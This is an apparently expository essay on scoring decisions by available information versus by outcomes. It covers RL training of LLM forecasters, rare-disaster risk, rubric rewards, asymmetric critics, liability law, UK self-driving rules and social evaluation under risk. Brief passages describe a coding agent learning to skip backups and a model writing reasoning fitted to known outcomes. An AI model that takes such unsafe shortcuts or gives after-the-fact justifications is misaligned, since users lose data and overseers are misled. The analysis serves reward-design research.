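Turtel and colleagues show that a model can learn from results anyway if it gets enough of them. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events, and 100,000 program-generated questions. For each question, they gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date and used the Brier score of its probability forecast as the reward. They used each question once, in date order. They then tested the model on 1,265 later questions, combining seven of its forecasts for each.

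| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

This is good evidence that scoring a model by outcomes can improve its judgment from available information, since the model had to forecast new events before knowing how they turned out. But training on 110,000 questions closed only about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market.

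Afifi and colleagues used far fewer questions, about 2,100, with a model that ran its own web searches. The model did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. They deliberately chose questions on which the market was undecided, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. So the training made the model less overconfident, but it didn't make the forecasts useful on average.

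The choice of scoring rule also matters more than the theory suggests. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one model on about 7,000 resolved questions with each of five proper scoring rules. All five favour the same honest forecast on average, but the calibration error ranged from 0.043 with the logarithmic rule to 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. The averaging identity determines which forecast training moves towards, but real training stops well before reaching it, and the rules correct different mistakes at different speeds. The main comparison used one run per rule, so chance may explain some of the differences.

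#### True probabilities and coin flips

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to isolate the cost of the noise. The experiment used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained a small language model in three ways:

- True answer: the model earned more the closer it came to the correct number.
- Coin flip: Levy treated the correct number as a percentage chance, flipped a coin weighted that way, and rewarded the model for being close to 100 or 0, depending on how the coin landed.
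- Format only: the model earned a reward for laying out its answer properly, whatever the number.

After 512 examples, the model that learned from true answers got about 75% of problems right, compared with about 67.5% for the format-only model and about 65% on average for the coin-flip model. Feedback from single results seemed to be slightly worse than no feedback about the answer. Levy concluded that knowing the true probabilities makes training faster by orders of magnitude. The experiment didn't measure that speedup, but it's plausible because distinguishing a 50% chance from a 55% chance takes hundreds of flips.

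Nobody knows the true probability of most real events, so in his thesis Levy used market prices as a substitute. He trained models on prices from the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Afterwards, even a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In a separate attempt to train on the results of resolved questions, the models ended up predicting 50% for every question.

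Those two attempts used different questions and sources of information as well as different rewards, so they don't show by themselves that training on market prices produces better forecasters. Levy also measured success by closeness to market prices, which favours a model trained on them.

In October 2026, Levy added a more serious caveat. All of the training had used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, and Levy now thinks this weakens the results for outcome-based training. The division could badly distort the coin-flip experiment. When the right answer is 60, it pushes the model towards 100, so the low score may reflect a faulty algorithm as well as noisy feedback. The failure on resolved questions is harder to explain this way, because the division makes forecasts too extreme, whereas those models became too cautious.

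### Disasters that training never sees

Noise is most dangerous when a rare result determines whether an action is worth taking. Suppose a coding agent can save 1 unit of time by skipping a backup before it changes a database, but once in 1,000 times something goes wrong and the loss is 5,000 units. The expected value of skipping the backup is 1 − 5,000/1,000 = −4 units each time, so the agent should never skip it.

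The chance that 100 uses pass without a disaster is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so in about nine training runs out of ten the agent would receive 100 small rewards for the shortcut and no penalty. With 1,000 uses, the chance of no disaster is still 37%. A developer would need about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing one disaster, and over 6,000 to measure the shortcut's value as two standard errors away from zero.

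The averaging identity still holds here. Across all possible training runs, the average reward is −4 per use, because a few runs include enormous losses. But a developer has only one run, and the agent will probably learn from it that skipping backups is safe.

Even when a disaster occurs in training, the methods described above can hide how bad it was. Raters who compare results would prefer the shortcut in 999 cases out of 1,000, so a preference model would favour it by ln 999, or about 6.9. In a GRPO group of eight attempts where one ends in disaster, that attempt scores about −2.6 and the others about +0.4, whether the loss is 50 or 5,000. Capping losses at 100 to keep training stable would change the shortcut's expected value from −4 to +0.9.

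Rare disasters are one of the best reasons to score decisions by the information available, because an evaluator who understands the risk can give the shortcut an ex ante score of −4 the first time the agent takes it. But such a small risk is difficult to estimate. The shortcut is worthwhile if disasters happen less than once in 5,000 uses, so an evaluator who thinks they happen once in 10,000 would score it at +0.5 and approve it every time.

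### Estimates in place of results

Market prices and an evaluator's risk estimates both replace a noisy result with someone's judgment. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between results and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. A result shows what happened in one event but gives little information about how probable it was. A price gives much more information about the probability, but it can be consistently too high or too low because trading is thin or traders copy one another.

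The better choice depends on how many results are available. Suppose events of some type happen half the time but the market prices them at 55%. The price is off by 5 percentage points, however many events the developer collects. The average of n results is typically off by 50/√n points, so results become more accurate than prices after about 100 events. With only ten events, prices would be much more accurate.

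Training on prices alone also teaches the model the market's mistakes. The 2025 paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* points out that such a model will struggle to beat the market, and recommends using prices and results together. It mentions an earlier scheme that did so. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, the scheme accepted any forecast between 60% and 75% as correct. This rewards forecasts that move from the price towards the result, but not forecasts of certainty.

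Neither method helps much with disasters that nobody has seen, because results won't include them and traders may know no more about the risk than the developer does.

### Rewarding forecasters for their reasoning

A developer can also avoid waiting for results by having an evaluator grade how the model reached its forecast. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way. The model researches a question in stages. At the end of each stage, it writes a summary of its evidence and current probabilities, then continues from the summary alone. Another language model, which isn't shown the result, grades each stage on its searches, treatment of evidence, inferences, probabilities, and summary accuracy. Each stage scores between 0 and 1, or −1 for a fatal error such as inventing a fact.

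They prove that these grades can train the same behaviour as results with less noise. The proof assumes that each grade is *calibrated*, meaning that it equals the final reward that someone could expect at that point. The average update is then the same, and its variance falls by:

average of (size of the direction)² × (variance of the reward that remains at that point)

A calibrated grade is effectively an ex ante score. For the shipments, the assistant picks B half the time, the direction has size 0.5 and B's variance is 16, so the reduction is 0.5 × 0.5² × 16 = 2, which is the difference between the variances of 2.6 and 0.6 given earlier.

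The rubric's grades aren't guaranteed to be calibrated, though, because it adds up points for good practice. A stage that scores 0.8 may not lead to an expected reward of 0.8.

Training with PPO improved the model's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, while training with GRPO improved it to 0.176. On 126 Polymarket questions, the PPO version scored 0.147, worse than the market's 0.134. The main comparisons don't include a model trained in the same way on results, so they can't show that grading the reasoning works better than grading results. The summaries also seem to matter a lot. When Chai and colleagues used PPO and the same rubric on a model that worked without the summaries, its ForecastBench score barely changed, from 0.198 to 0.197, and its Polymarket score got worse.

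Han and colleagues prefer grading by results because a developer who grades reasoning is rewarding something other than what it wants, which is accurate forecasts. Chai and colleagues' own data give this concern some support. They checked 150 attempts at 30 live questions for errors in reasoning, and the attempts with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. They take this as evidence that results can't reveal bad reasoning. It could equally mean that the errors they looked for have little effect on accuracy, in which case a model could learn to avoid them without forecasting any better. Thirty questions are too few to show which explanation is right.

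#### Reasons that come after the answer

Training on outcomes may also damage the model's reasoning. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for a single realized outcome can encourage it to write arguments that fit the known answer instead of the evidence it had at the time. For example, if a model forecasts with great confidence that a ship will be late because the ship's name sounds unlucky, and the ship is late, training reinforces both the forecast and the argument.

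With enough different events, the averaging identity should correct this, because ships with unlucky names will arrive on time as often as other ships. The correction fails if the model can recognize individual events. For this reason, Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question only once in their 2025 experiments. When they trained a model on old questions again, it overfitted severely and in effect memorized the outcomes.

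*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tested whether models can forecast past events while pretending not to know the results, and compared their forecasts with those of models that didn't know them. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length showed the least sign of this knowledge in their explanations, yet their forecasts differed most from those of models that didn't know the results. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning teaches models to justify predictions instead of deriving them. This is weak evidence about the cause, because these models differ from others in many ways besides their training. It is stronger evidence that an explanation can't prove a model ignored the result, even if it shows no sign of that knowledge.

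Another experiment suggests that the choice of reward for reasoning sometimes hardly matters. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trained a small model to predict how people's answers would divide on questions where they disagree. One version rewarded the model's reasoning with a proper scoring rule, and the other used a single sampled answer. The two versions did not differ reliably across three repeats. The model's final predictions were almost the same whatever reasoning came before them, so neither reward depended much on the reasoning.

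Given that result, developers could swap in different reasoning for the same question and see whether the forecast changes before they pay to have reasoning graded. If it does change, they could compare the grades with Brier scores once the events resolve, and keep only the parts of the rubric that predict better forecasts.

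## What counts as available information

An ex ante score depends on whose information the evaluator uses. Suppose a trader gives an assistant shipping records that show shipment B has a 20% chance of paying 10. The assistant misreads them, believes the chance is 50%, and recommends B. It didn't ask the harbour office whether B's port was open. The office would have said yes, which would have raised the chance to about 27%. The ship later sinks, and the evaluator knows it.

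| Information used | Chance that B pays | Value of recommending B |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant believed | 50% | 5 |
| What was in its input | 20% | 2 |
| What it could have found by asking | 27% | 2.67 |
| What the evaluator knows | 0% | 0 |

Shipment A is still worth 1, so the evaluator's own knowledge is the only basis on which recommending B looks like a mistake.

Scoring an assistant by its beliefs would let it raise its grade by being optimistic. Those beliefs are still useful for judging honesty, since a chatbot that tells a shopper something it believes to be false has done worse than make an error. Scoring by the input removes the reward for optimism and makes the assistant responsible for noticing a warning on page 90 of a document the trader supplied. But an assistant scored this way has little reason to look beyond its input.

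### When a question is worth asking

Suppose there is a 25% chance that B's port is closed, in which case B pays nothing. If the port is open, B is worth 2.67, so before anyone asks it is worth 0.75 × 2.67 = 2, as before. Asking the harbour office costs 0.05 in time and trouble. The *value of information* is what the answer adds to the expected value of the decision:

value of asking = average, over the possible answers, of the best expected value given that answer − best expected value without asking

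The assistant should recommend B if the port is open and A if it is closed. Asking first gives an average payoff of 0.75 × 2.67 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25, compared with 2 without asking. The question therefore adds 0.25, but asking it carries a penalty of 0.05, so an assistant that doesn't ask has a regret of 0.20.

That is the basis of a duty to inquire. The regret is 0.20 whether the port turns out to be open or closed, because the assistant didn't know which when it decided not to ask. An evaluator who penalised the assistant for this decision only if the port turned out to be closed would be scoring the result.

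An evaluator who ignores this duty can reward ignorance. Suppose the evaluator calculates regret from only what the assistant knew when it made its recommendation. An assistant that never asks and always recommends B has a regret of 0. One that asks can't do better than 0, and it will do worse if it ever misunderstands the reply.

Scoring the expected value instead of the regret mostly solves this, since the assistant that asks averages 2.25 and the other averages 2. But when the port is closed, the informed recommendation of A scores 1, while the uninformed recommendation of B scores 2 given what that assistant knew. An evaluator who judged each answer by what its assistant knew would prefer B, the worse answer.

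The duty has limits, because a question is useless if no answer would change the recommendation. In this example, with B's overall chance of paying held at 20%, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a closure is above 5%. An evaluator who knows that the port was closed may overestimate that chance, as the section on hindsight explains. Questions also use up the trader's patience, so an assistant that checks everything isn't being usefully careful.

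An assistant that can't contact the harbour office can still say, "Buy B if the port is open." That advice gives the trader nearly all the benefit of asking the office. If the assistant needed a search tool and the developer didn't provide one, the developer is at fault. What counts as available therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator is scoring the assistant or its developer.

### Evaluators who know too much

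The opposite error is to hold the assistant to facts it couldn't have found. In Jackson's drug case, an evaluator who demands the best drug never approves the safe one and approves a gamble half the time. Training a model to copy a fully informed expert would cause the same problem. The expert always gives the cure, which is drug X for half the patients and drug Y for the other half. A model that can't tell these patients apart would learn to pick X or Y at random instead of giving the safe drug, which the expert never gives.

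Reinforcement learning has a subtler version of this error. In many tasks, an agent observes only part of its situation. A simulated robot might receive camera images, while the simulator stores the exact position of every object. *Actor-critic* methods train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Since only the actor is needed after training, developers can give the critic the simulator's full *state*. The actor has only its *history*, meaning everything it has observed and done so far.

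Baisero and Amato's *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) shows that the value given the state, averaged over the states the agent might be in, generally differs from the value given the agent's history. In one example, the state is equally likely to be GOOD or BAD and never changes. GOOD always produces the observation "good", while BAD produces "good" or "bad" at random.

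Suppose the agent gets one observation, guesses that the state matches it, and earns 1 if the guess is right. The guess is always right in the GOOD state, which therefore has a value of 1, and right half the time in the BAD state, which has a value of 0.5.

| Observation | Chance of the GOOD state | Average of the state values | True value of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2/3 | 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.83 | 0.67 |
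| "bad" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The estimates in the third column are wrong because the BAD state's value of 0.5 mixes two situations. An agent in that state guesses correctly if it saw "bad" and wrongly if it saw "good". A critic whose only input is the state can't distinguish the two.

The error can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed 0.75 instead of guessing, and at this stage of training it chooses each option half the time, regardless of what it has seen. Training on the critic's values would lead it to guess after "good" and take the 0.75 after "bad", when it should do the opposite.

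Baisero and Amato fix this by giving the critic both the state and the history. An agent that saw "good" then has a value of 1 in the GOOD state and 0 in the BAD state, which average to the correct 0.67. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) restates the result that a critic with only the state gives a biased update even when its values are well defined, and that adding the state to the history leaves the average update unchanged.

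An evaluator can safely know more than the assistant, provided the evaluator also considers what the assistant had seen and the extra knowledge averages out over many cases. It won't average out if the evaluator judges each case as simply right or wrong.

### Negligence and strict liability

When an accident leads to a claim, courts may have to decide what someone should have known. Under *negligence*, people who cause harm pay only if they took less care than was reasonable at the time, so the rule resembles an ex ante score. *Strict liability* resembles an ex post score because people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

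The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a company runs delivery vans, and an accident causes 100 units of harm.

| Care on each trip | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Company's expected cost under negligence |
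|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Basic checks | 3 | 4% | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Thorough checks | 6 | 3% | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Basic checks cost 3 units and prevent 6 units of expected harm, so omitting them is negligent. Thorough checks cost 3 more units but prevent only 1 more unit of expected harm, so the law doesn't require them.

A company under strict liability pays the whole total, so it chooses basic checks, which have the lowest total at 7. Under negligence it also chooses basic checks, because they are the cheapest way to avoid liability. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, proves this in general for accidents that only the injurer can prevent, and credits the result to John Brown's 1973 work. Shavell assumes that injurers don't mind risk, that damages equal the harm, and that courts set the standard of care correctly.

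#### How often to take the risk

Strict liability and negligence differ in how much risky activity they encourage. Shavell (1980) first worked this out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, using the example of drivers and pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing when an accident happens anyway, and so has no reason to consider the remaining danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to drive.

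Suppose a van company's first daily trip is worth 12 to it, and further trips are worth 9, 6, 4 and 2. Under strict liability each trip costs the company 7, so it makes two. Under negligence each trip costs it only 3, so it makes four. The two extra trips are worth 10 in total, but their combined cost to the company and everyone else is 14.

An AI company that only has to be careful would have the same reason to deploy its system too widely. But in the model, the injurer receives the whole benefit of the activity. If users of a medical assistant gain much more than they pay for it, making the company pay for every harm could lead it to offer the assistant to too few people.

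Victims can also affect the risk. Strict liability usually includes a defence against careless victims, which gives pedestrians a reason to cross carefully but not to walk less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can get both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss.

When the victims are customers, the case for strict liability depends largely on how well they know the risk. In Shavell's example, restaurants that take due care don't pay for the food poisoning that still occurs. Customers who know the risk allow for it when they decide how often to eat out, but customers who underestimate it eat out too often. Under strict liability, the price of a meal includes the expected cost of illness, so customers' mistakes about the risk don't matter, at least for harm that money can compensate.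 This seems a fairly strong argument for strict liability for AI advice, because users often can't tell how reliable it is.

Courts nevertheless use strict liability sparingly. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises them for reserving it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Under that test, strict liability could cease to apply to an AI system once its use became common.

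#### What courts and companies have to find out

A court applying strict liability needs to know only how much harm the injurer caused. Under negligence, it also has to work out how much care was appropriate and how much the injurer took. Some kinds of care, such as checking the mirror often while driving, leave no evidence. A negligence standard can't include such care, but strict liability still gives drivers a reason to take it.

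The rules also affect whether companies look for problems. Suppose half of all systems have a hidden fault that causes 10 units of expected harm. Repairing a system costs 6 units, and a test that reveals the fault costs 1.

- Without the test, repairing every system costs 6 each and prevents 5 units of expected harm, so it isn't worthwhile.
- With the test, the company repairs only the faulty half, at an average cost of 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.

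Testing is therefore the best policy. A company under strict liability would test, because it would spend 4 instead of an expected 5. If a court instead judges negligence by what the company actually knew, the company can avoid spending the 4 by never testing, since it then has no duty to repair and pays nothing. The incentive to test returns if the court asks what a reasonable company would have found out, because skipping the test is then negligent and the company can expect to pay 5.

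### The EU's state-of-knowledge defence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines the two standards. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, however careful they were, and it explicitly counts software as a product. But the claimant normally has to prove the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Harm alone doesn't make a product defective, and neither does the later release of a better one.

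Results can still be evidence. If an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. It does the same if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". The relevant time is when the product went on the market or while the manufacturer controlled it, which includes being able to update it. Because the test doesn't depend on what the company itself knew, a company can't excuse a dangerous fault in an AI medical assistant by saying that none of its staff had read the published research that would have revealed it. Including the period of control also suggests that a company that can still update its system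 has to keep up with new research.

This is harsher than the duty to inquire described above, because the defence has no wording about the effort needed to find the defect. That effort matters a great deal for language models, since almost any fault would be visible to someone who typed the right prompt, but nobody can try every prompt. If courts treat a fault as discoverable whenever some prompt would reveal it, AI companies will rarely be able to use the defence. If courts instead ask whether known testing methods could have found the fault, companies could still sometimes use it.

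The defence will also vary between member states, which may exclude it under certain conditions. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products, and Hungary limits it for medicines.

Member states must have the rules in national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Several countries looked likely to be late. Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria had no government bill before parliament as of 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). EU lawmakers are also divided over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s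 centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

The trader who lost money on shipment B would get nothing under the directive, even if the assistant was defective. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property unless the property is used only for work, loss of data that isn't used for work at all, and the losses that follow from these, but not a bad investment on its own.

### Careful and competent drivers

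Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use the roads. The principles must aim for a standard of driving, with vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for a result, with roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) set the minimum standard at that of a careful and competent driver. The Department considers this higher than the standard of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Assessors would judge a vehicle mainly by its behaviour, such as whether it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic laws and adapts to the weather.

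The Department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out. Its reasons resemble the case for scoring decisions by the information available beforehand. Trials in Britain are too small to provide enough data, a fair benchmark is hard to find because risk varies between roads, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

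A rough calculation supports the point about data. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every 5 million miles, and a self-driving fleet has 20% fewer. Over 400 million miles, the fleet would have about 64 crashes instead of 80. A count of 64 typically varies by about 8 through chance alone, so the gap of 16 is only two standard errors. Much larger improvements show up sooner. The Department cites research by Waymo, an American operator, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. At the crash rate assumed here, that would mean about 2 crashes instead of 11.

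After authorisation, the government must report every year on how safely self-driving vehicles perform, including whether they meet both aims. Checking results separately from authorisation is sensible because the Department predicts that careful behaviour will make the roads safer, and only results can confirm this.

Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the principles as a draft in late November 2026, and the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* puts the remaining legislation in the second half of 2027.

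Comparing a vehicle with a human driver also doesn't settle which information the vehicle should have used. Suppose its sensors detect a child behind a parked van, where no human driver could have seen anyone, and it doesn't slow down. A careful human wouldn't have slowed down either, so the vehicle might meet the minimum standard. But the child's position was in its input, so an evaluator scoring by available information should mark the decision as bad even if the child never steps into the road.

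## When one policy affects many people: individual prospects or final distributions

A safety standard for self-driving vehicles, or a change to an assistant's training, affects many people. An evaluator can judge such a policy by how good its prospects are for each person, or by how good each possible pattern of gains and losses would be for the whole group. The two judgments can conflict even when everyone agrees on the odds.

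Economists call the two approaches ex ante and ex post. These names invite confusion because they don't mean what they mean for scores. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish them by the order of the steps:

- Ex ante evaluation works out each person's expected welfare and then combines those figures.
- Ex post evaluation judges each possible final distribution of welfare and then averages those judgments over chance.

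Both approaches rate a policy before anyone knows how it will turn out, so both produce a kind of ex ante score. Clearer names would be "judging by individual prospects" and "judging by final distributions."

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that makes the two approaches agree, given three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of risky prospects follows expected utility.
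2. The ranking for the group as a whole does too.
3. If one policy is at least as good as another for everyone's prospects, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. This is the *ex ante Pareto* principle.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, and a coin toss that decides who gains. In one version, both gain on heads and neither gains on tails. In the other, only Ann gains on heads and only Bob gains on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of gaining in both versions, so the third assumption makes the two versions equally good.

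Let V(*a*, *b*) be the group value of Ann gaining *a* and Bob gaining *b*, and set V(0, 0) to 0. By the second assumption:

½ V(*a*, *b*) + ½ × 0 = ½ V(*a*, 0) + ½ V(0, *b*)

So V(*a*, *b*) = V(*a*, 0) + V(0, *b*). When a choice affects only Ann, the group ranking has to match hers, so V(*a*, 0) is her utility multiplied by a fixed weight. The same is true for Bob. The group's value is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities, with equal weights if it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. An expected sum equals the sum of expected values, so the order of the steps no longer matters.

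Amartya Sen objected that these utilities may not measure well-being. They could, for instance, be its square root, in which case people would be cautious about risking their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each would then have a total utility of about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 if one had 10 units and the other had none. The theorem therefore allows some concern for equality of well-being, but how much depends on how cautious people should be about risk.

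### A coin toss for one prize

Peter Diamond criticized the second assumption in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob both want a prize that they can't share, and it is worth 1 to either of them.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Toss a coin | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 0.5, Bob 0.5 |

The total is always 1, so Harsanyi's rule ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Someone who wants equal prospects can agree with him, but someone who looks only at final distributions can't, because one person ends up with everything either way.

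Harsanyi replied that Ann and Bob had already been through a "great lottery of life" that decided who they would be, so another lottery adds nothing. Bob probably wouldn't accept this. Fleurbaey (2009) gives a better reply in *Assessing risky social situations*. If losing after a fair toss is better than losing without one, the description of the outcome should include the toss. The second assumption then still holds, but an evaluator needs to know more than who got what to judge an outcome fairly.

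### Equal prospects with shared or separate losses

Suppose an assistant advises 1,000 traders choosing between shipment A, which returns 1 for certain, and shipment B, which has a 20% chance of returning 10. The traders' goods for B can travel on separate ships that succeed or fail independently, or all on one ship.

Fleurbaey proposes valuing each possible final distribution by the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averaging these values, weighted by their probabilities. One version of his formula averages the square roots of everyone's welfare and squares the result, which gives extra weight to people who end up with little.

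| Policy | Expected value for each trader | Possible final distributions | Fleurbaey's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend A | 1 | Everyone gets 1 | 1 |
| Recommend B, separate ships | 2 | About 200 get 10 and 800 get 0 | (0.2 × √10)² = 0.4 |
| Recommend B, one ship | 2 | All get 10 (20%) or all get 0 (80%) | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 |

Judged by individual prospects, B is better than A regardless of the number of ships. On Fleurbaey's measure, B is the best policy with one ship and the worst with separate ships, because only separate ships leave some traders much better off than others.

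Many people would have the opposite reaction, since a single ship can ruin everyone at once. Fleurbaey suspects that people fear catastrophe because they worry that a disaster for one generation will endanger the next. An evaluation that includes everyone affected already counts that harm. Likewise, if the traders could borrow from one another after separate losses but not after a shared one, a shared loss would be worse for each of them, and the evaluator should lower the figure of 0.

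### Deciding as if fully informed

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012) that ex ante Pareto can conflict with rationality. They start from a real decision. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine breast cancer screening for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms slightly outweighed the benefits. But screening would have helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

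Their simplified case involves two boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. Full sight is worth 1. One medicine leaves both boys with a considerable impairment, worth 0.8. The other gives one boy full sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the one who gets full sight. The second medicine gives each boy better prospects, since its expected value for him is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825, compared with 0.8 for the first.

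Teresa cares about the worse off, and if she knew which boy would do badly, she would choose the first medicine for his sake. The argument is then short:

1. If the second medicine would favour Adam, a fully informed Teresa would choose the first.
2. If it would favour Bill, she would also choose the first.
3. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and she should choose it now.

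Teresa might defend the second medicine by telling each boy that, as far as anyone knew, it was in his interest. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that she knows a fully informed guardian would object on behalf of one of them, and that the objection stands even though she doesn't know which boy it is.

The principle is narrower than a demand to choose whatever turns out best. It doesn't apply to Jackson's drug case, because someone with full information would prefer drug X to the safe drug in one situation and the safe drug to X in the other. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also exclude cases where only one person is affected or where everyone gains or loses together, as with the single ship. With separate ships, someone who used the square-root measure would almost certainly prefer A after learning every result. They would prefer B only if at least 317 of the 1,000 ships paid, and the expected number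 is about 200.

The argument shows that someone who would sacrifice part of the total to help the worse off can't always follow everyone's individual prospects. It doesn't show that equality matters. A utilitarian with full information would choose the second medicine, because 1 + 0.65 is more than 0.8 + 0.8. Even an egalitarian might choose it if giving both boys a fair chance makes the unequal result less unfair.

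Mongin and Pivato give another reason to distrust unanimous preferences. Suppose there are three possible situations, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. Policy G pays Ann and Bob 100 each in the first and third situations, and policy H pays them 100 each in the second. Ann privately learns that the third situation is not the real one, and Bob privately learns that the first is not. Each now expects about 96 from G and 4 from H, so both prefer G. But together they know enough to conclude that the second situation is the real one, in which G pays nothing. An assistant that had heard from both should recommend H.

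### The defence of individual prospects

In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), the philosopher Caspar Hare argues that people should do what is best in expectation for each person affected. He reasons that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many dealings with individuals can add up to a dealing with a group. If it is fine to recommend B to each of 1,000 traders in separate conversations, it is hard to see how the recommendations could be wrong together.

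Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could answer that inequality exists only between people, so looking at one conversation at a time would not reveal it. That answer works fairly well for Teresa, who is distributing her own resource, but less well for an adviser whom each trader has asked for help. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that someone's agent may have good reason to follow that person's expected interests, though they think public officials must also consider how benefits are distributed. By extension, an assistant should probably advise each trader on that trader's prospects, while a regulator setting rules for the assistant should also consider who ends up badly off.

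A review of Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness* describes a similar dispute about a rescue. Suppose a rescuer who knew who was where would have no preference between saving one person in 3 hours and a different person in 2.5 hours. One view is that a rescuer who doesn't know who is where may also have no preference, because they would have none if they knew. Hare says they should take the shorter route, because it gives everyone better prospects. Hare seems right, since the rescuer has a reason to take the shorter route and none to take the longer one.

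"Better prospects for everyone" is less clear than it sounds. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe them. Adam has a 50% chance of full sight from the second medicine, but "the boy who will do badly" has no chance, and that boy may be Adam. Unless we limit which descriptions count, the principle gives inconsistent results.

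Contractualists, who hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, have a related disagreement. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues against basing people's claims on their expected value and recommends an ex post approach. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people don't know. On this view, if Bill's genes already guaranteed that the second medicine would fail him, his complaint would keep its full strength even though nobody had tested them.

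### A million users with the same advice

These writers discuss ethics and public policy, so applying their distinction to an AI assistant's record is an inference. Suppose an assistant recommends B to a million traders, and an evaluator wants to judge the advice by their average result. How much the evaluator can learn from that average depends on how many ships carry the traders' goods.

| Ships | Traders per ship | Standard error of the average |
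|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 4 |

If every trader has a separate ship, the average will be almost exactly 2, and B will clearly be better than A. If they all share one ship, a million results amount to one trial, so the average will be either 10 or 0. Four times in five it will be 0, and good advice will look disastrous.

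An evaluator who counts users instead of ships won't notice the problem. With 100 ships, treating the users as independent gives a standard error of 0.004, which is 100 times too small. With one ship, every user has the same result, so the usual calculation gives a standard error of zero.

Luck is often only partly shared, for example when ships sail separately but face the same weather. If the results of any two users have a correlation of *r*, then *n* users are worth:

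number of independent trials = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

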